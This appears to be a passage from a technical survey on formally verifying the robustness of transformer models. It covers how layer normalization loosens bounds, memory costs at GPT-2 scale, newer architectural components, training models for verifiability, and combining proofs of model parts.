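Shi and colleagues bound each square $(x_i - \mu)^2$ from below by a line, which is zero if the range of $x_i - \mu$ includes zero. For example, a vector with 256 coordinates, half of them 1 and half −1, has standard deviation 1 and length 16. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of size 2 can flip the sign of any single coordinate, so every range includes zero and every square gets a lower bound of zero. Only $s$ then keeps the divisor positive. If $s$ is 0.00001, the verifier must allow for division by about 0.003, which multiplies the vector by about 316.

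No allowed input comes close to this. A perturbation of size 2 can shorten the vector from 16 to 14 at most, so the true standard deviation is at least 0.875 and the true factor is at most 1.14. The verifier overestimates the factor because its bounds allow all 256 coordinates to approach zero together, although no allowed perturbation can move every coordinate that far. Ataei's result on the variance in GPT-2's layer normalization comes from the same mistake.

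Researchers have avoided the division in layer normalization in several ways. Shi et al., Liu et al., and Liao et al. subtract the mean but don't divide. The competition's vision transformers use batch normalization, which divides by values saved from training and is therefore a fixed linear operation at test time. Havens et al. shorten only the vectors that exceed a set length. Ataei keeps GPT-2's normalization but places the perturbation after it, so the certificate doesn't have to cover the normalization.

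Shi and colleagues measured the effect by training the same classifiers with standard normalization and with their modified version. The nearest word that changed the prediction was about 15 away in $\ell_2$ distance in the standard models, and about 1 or less in the modified ones. The embeddings are therefore on different scales, so the raw radii aren't comparable. The table instead gives the average certified radius as a share of the distance to the nearest word that changed the prediction.

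| Model | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, modified | Share certified, standard | Share certified, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 91.7% | 91.5% | 0.13% | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 92.0% | 91.5% | 0.016% | 14% |
| SST, 1 layer | 83.0% | 83.2% | 0.082% | 69% |
| SST, 2 layers | 82.5% | 83.5% | 0.017% | 50% |

Removing the division multiplied the certified share by about 370 to 2,900 and changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. No improvement to the bounds on attention has had as large an effect on models this shallow.

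Removing the division from normalization lowers accuracy only slightly in these models, but the loss may be larger in deeper ones. Shi and colleagues also trained the classifiers with no normalization at all, and these were about as accurate as the others, so normalization apparently contributes little in models with one or two layers. Deep transformers usually need it for stable training. A developer also can't remove the division from a finished model without changing its outputs, so someone would have to train a new model, and the certificate would apply to that one.

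### Input length and memory

An attention head computes one score for each pair of positions, so doubling the input length quadruples the number of scores. The table gives this number for three of the verified models and for GPT-2 small at maximum input length. The counts exclude any extra token a model adds for classification.

| Model | Tokens | Layers × heads | Attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|
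| First competition model | 4 | 2 × 3 | 96 |
| Second competition model | 16 | 3 × 3 | 2,304 |
| Largest classifier of Shi and colleagues | 32 | 3 × 4 | 12,288 |
| GPT-2 small | 1,024 | 12 × 12 | 150,994,944 |

In GPT-2, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which reduces the last count to about 76 million. That is still about 6,000 times as many as in the largest classifier.

Each of these scores is a sum of 64 products of a query entry and a key entry, so GPT-2 has about 4.8 billion such products. If a verifier gave each product one adjustable slope, as BuFFeT's optimized version does for each bound, the slopes alone would take about 19 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. The Adam optimizer also stores two running averages per slope, which would bring the total to about 58 gigabytes, compared with about half a gigabyte for GPT-2's weights. The linear bounds would take additional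 memory.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of splitting verification across two graphics cards to reduce memory use. Their first method, which uses interval bounds, splits both the weights and the verifier's coefficient matrices. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut the memory needed per card from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. Their second method splits only the weights. Each card stores half of them, assembles the full matrix for a layer just before using it, and then discards it. This method gives the same bounds as a single card, and it reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% in feed-forward networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer.

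The second method saved little or no memory in branch and bound, where the slopes take up most of the space. On a medium-sized convolutional network, peak memory per card fell by 3%, from 960 to 930 megabytes. On one digit classifier, with 1.5 megabytes of weights and about 1.5 gigabytes of slopes, memory per card rose slightly because of communication between the cards. It also rose slightly on a larger convolutional network with about 95 megabytes of weights and more than 4 gigabytes of slopes, where the verifier proved the property without having to split anything.

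The only transformer in these tests was the first competition model, which has two layers and about 75,000 parameters. Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to fix three operations in the software that assumed each batch held only one subproblem. The verifier then processed 78 subproblems in 10 rounds, with the same results as on a single card. It used 1,020 megabytes per card, and the weights took up only 0.3 of those, so splitting them could not have made a noticeable difference. The experiment shows that the method runs correctly on a transformer, but not that it makes larger transformers verifiable.

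Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose the obvious next step, which is to split the slopes as well. Branch and bound also suits many cards, because each can work on different subproblems. But more hardware doesn't tighten any relaxation. In the worst case, each additional level of splitting doubles the number of subproblems, so twice as many cards allow only one more level. More memory would therefore help most where the bounds are already nearly tight enough.

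### Components of current models

Many current language models also contain components that the models in the opening table lack. Some of these add little difficulty to verification, but others bring back problems that the verified models were designed to avoid.

The Gaussian error linear unit (GELU) is a smooth relative of the ReLU that GPT-2 and BERT use in their feed-forward layers. It takes one number as input, so a verifier can bound it with one line above and one below. Ataei's experiments with CROWN on complete GPT-2 layers included it. However, splitting a GELU's input range never makes the function exactly linear, whereas one split is enough for a ReLU. Nearly all the gains from branch and bound on vision transformers came from splitting ReLUs, so the same gains may not be available with GELUs. The TinyBERT models of Liu and colleagues also use ReLUs.

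Rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, should not make verification harder. At a fixed position, the rotation is multiplication by a fixed matrix, which linear bounds and zonotopes handle exactly. It becomes a problem only if an edit inserts or deletes a word, because that shifts the position of every later word.

Gated units are harder to verify because they compute two vectors from the same input and multiply them entry by entry. The feed-forward part therefore multiplies two varying quantities, as attention does. A verifier can bound these products with the same planes it uses for attention, but each product adds another gap between the bound and the true value. None of the studies in the table tests this.

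Root-mean-square (RMS) normalization divides a vector by the root of the average square of its coordinates, without subtracting the mean. To make their models verifiable, Shi and colleagues removed the division from layer normalization but kept the mean subtraction, which adds no difficulty to verification. Their modified classifiers are therefore a poor guide to models that use RMS normalization, which keeps the division.

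A mixture of experts contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. If the router chooses 2 of 8 experts, each token has 28 possible pairs, and 32 tokens have about $10^{46}$ combinations in a single layer. The verifier can ignore the other experts if it proves that the router's choices stay the same throughout the perturbation set. Where it can't prove this, it has to consider several experts, and the output may jump when the choice changes.

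A small version of this problem arose in one of the competition's benchmarks, which comes from database software where one network chooses which of several others will answer. According to Ladner and colleagues, such a switch is inconvenient for verifiers or unsupported, so the benchmark's developers trained one larger network to replace the whole arrangement.

When a model generates text, it makes a discrete choice at every step, because it picks one token and then reads that token as part of the next input. Until a new version in 2026, the competition's standard specification format could not express a property that applies the same network several times. The new version lets people state the problem, but the verifier still has to follow every token the model might pick.

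A tool's list of supported operations gives little indication of how well it handles these difficulties. The developers of α,β-CROWN and PyRAT say their tools support transformers. This means the tools can compute sound bounds for the operations, but those bounds may be far too loose to prove anything about a large model.

### Training models that are easier to verify

A developer can build a model with tighter bounds instead of building a better verifier. The table gives three examples, with the share of correct predictions before and after the change. For the language model, this is the share of next tokens it predicts correctly.

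| Change | Model | Before | After | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division in layer normalization | Two-layer Yelp classifier | 92.0% | 91.5% | Certified share of the distance to a harmful word rises from 0.016% to 14% |
| Training with interval bounds | One-layer film review classifier | 82.0% | 78.4% | Sentences certified against six synonyms rise from 38.7% to 76.6% |
| Limits on all weights, with no layer normalization | Language model with 145 million parameters | 39.4% | 21.2% | Lipschitz bound below 10 |

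The results on the two classifiers support this approach. The classifiers lose at most a few percentage points of accuracy, and the gains are larger than those from most new relaxations. But both have at most two layers and choose between two classes. The language model lost almost half of its correct predictions, and when Newhouse and colleagues loosened the limits enough to restore its accuracy, the bound became too large to be useful.

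Training with interval bounds also becomes harder with depth, as the failed attempt on BERT showed. Training on attacked images avoids this problem because it needs no bounds, but it doesn't directly tighten the bounds.

The competition's vision transformers classify only 60% and 62% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their certified accuracy cannot exceed these figures, because it counts only correct predictions that are proven stable. The convolutional network that Menon and colleagues used for comparison reached 87.0%. The transformers' low accuracy may come from their small size, from training on attacked images, or from both.

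The second competition model is more accurate than the first. It was trained with a small penalty for loose interval bounds, but it also has one more layer, smaller patches and a smaller perturbation in training. Comparing the two models therefore doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by making a model verifiable. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models with and without each of these changes.

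### Proving parts and combining the proofs

A third approach is to divide the model into parts and verify each one separately. One proof might show that every allowed input leads to a hidden vector inside some set, and another that every vector in that set leads to the right class. Together, the two proofs cover the whole model. Each part is a smaller problem, and researchers can use a different method for each.

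Some evidence suggests that a better method for one part of a model can help verify the whole. Vertex-CROWN certified far more images than CROWN on the task of telling a 0 from a 1 by solving one step of attention exactly. Ataei's certificates for single heads could also one day serve as parts of a larger proof.

Verifying a transformer in parts is difficult because the second proof has to hold for a set containing every vector that the first part can produce. If the set is a box or a ball, it limits how far each vector can move but doesn't capture how the vectors move together, which causes the same error as treating the two terms of $x - x$ as independent. If each of 12 layers makes the set 10% wider than necessary and these factors multiply, the last set is about three times as wide as necessary. The growth of errors in attention would make it wider still.

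The sets also have to be small enough for the later proofs to work. Ataei's certificates were already fairly loose for changes of 2%, and most word substitutions would probably move the vectors further than that.

Passing linear bounds or a zonotope from one part of the model to the next would preserve more of the relationships between the vectors. But this requires storing coefficients for many shared variables at every position, which brings back the memory problem that dividing the model was meant to avoid.
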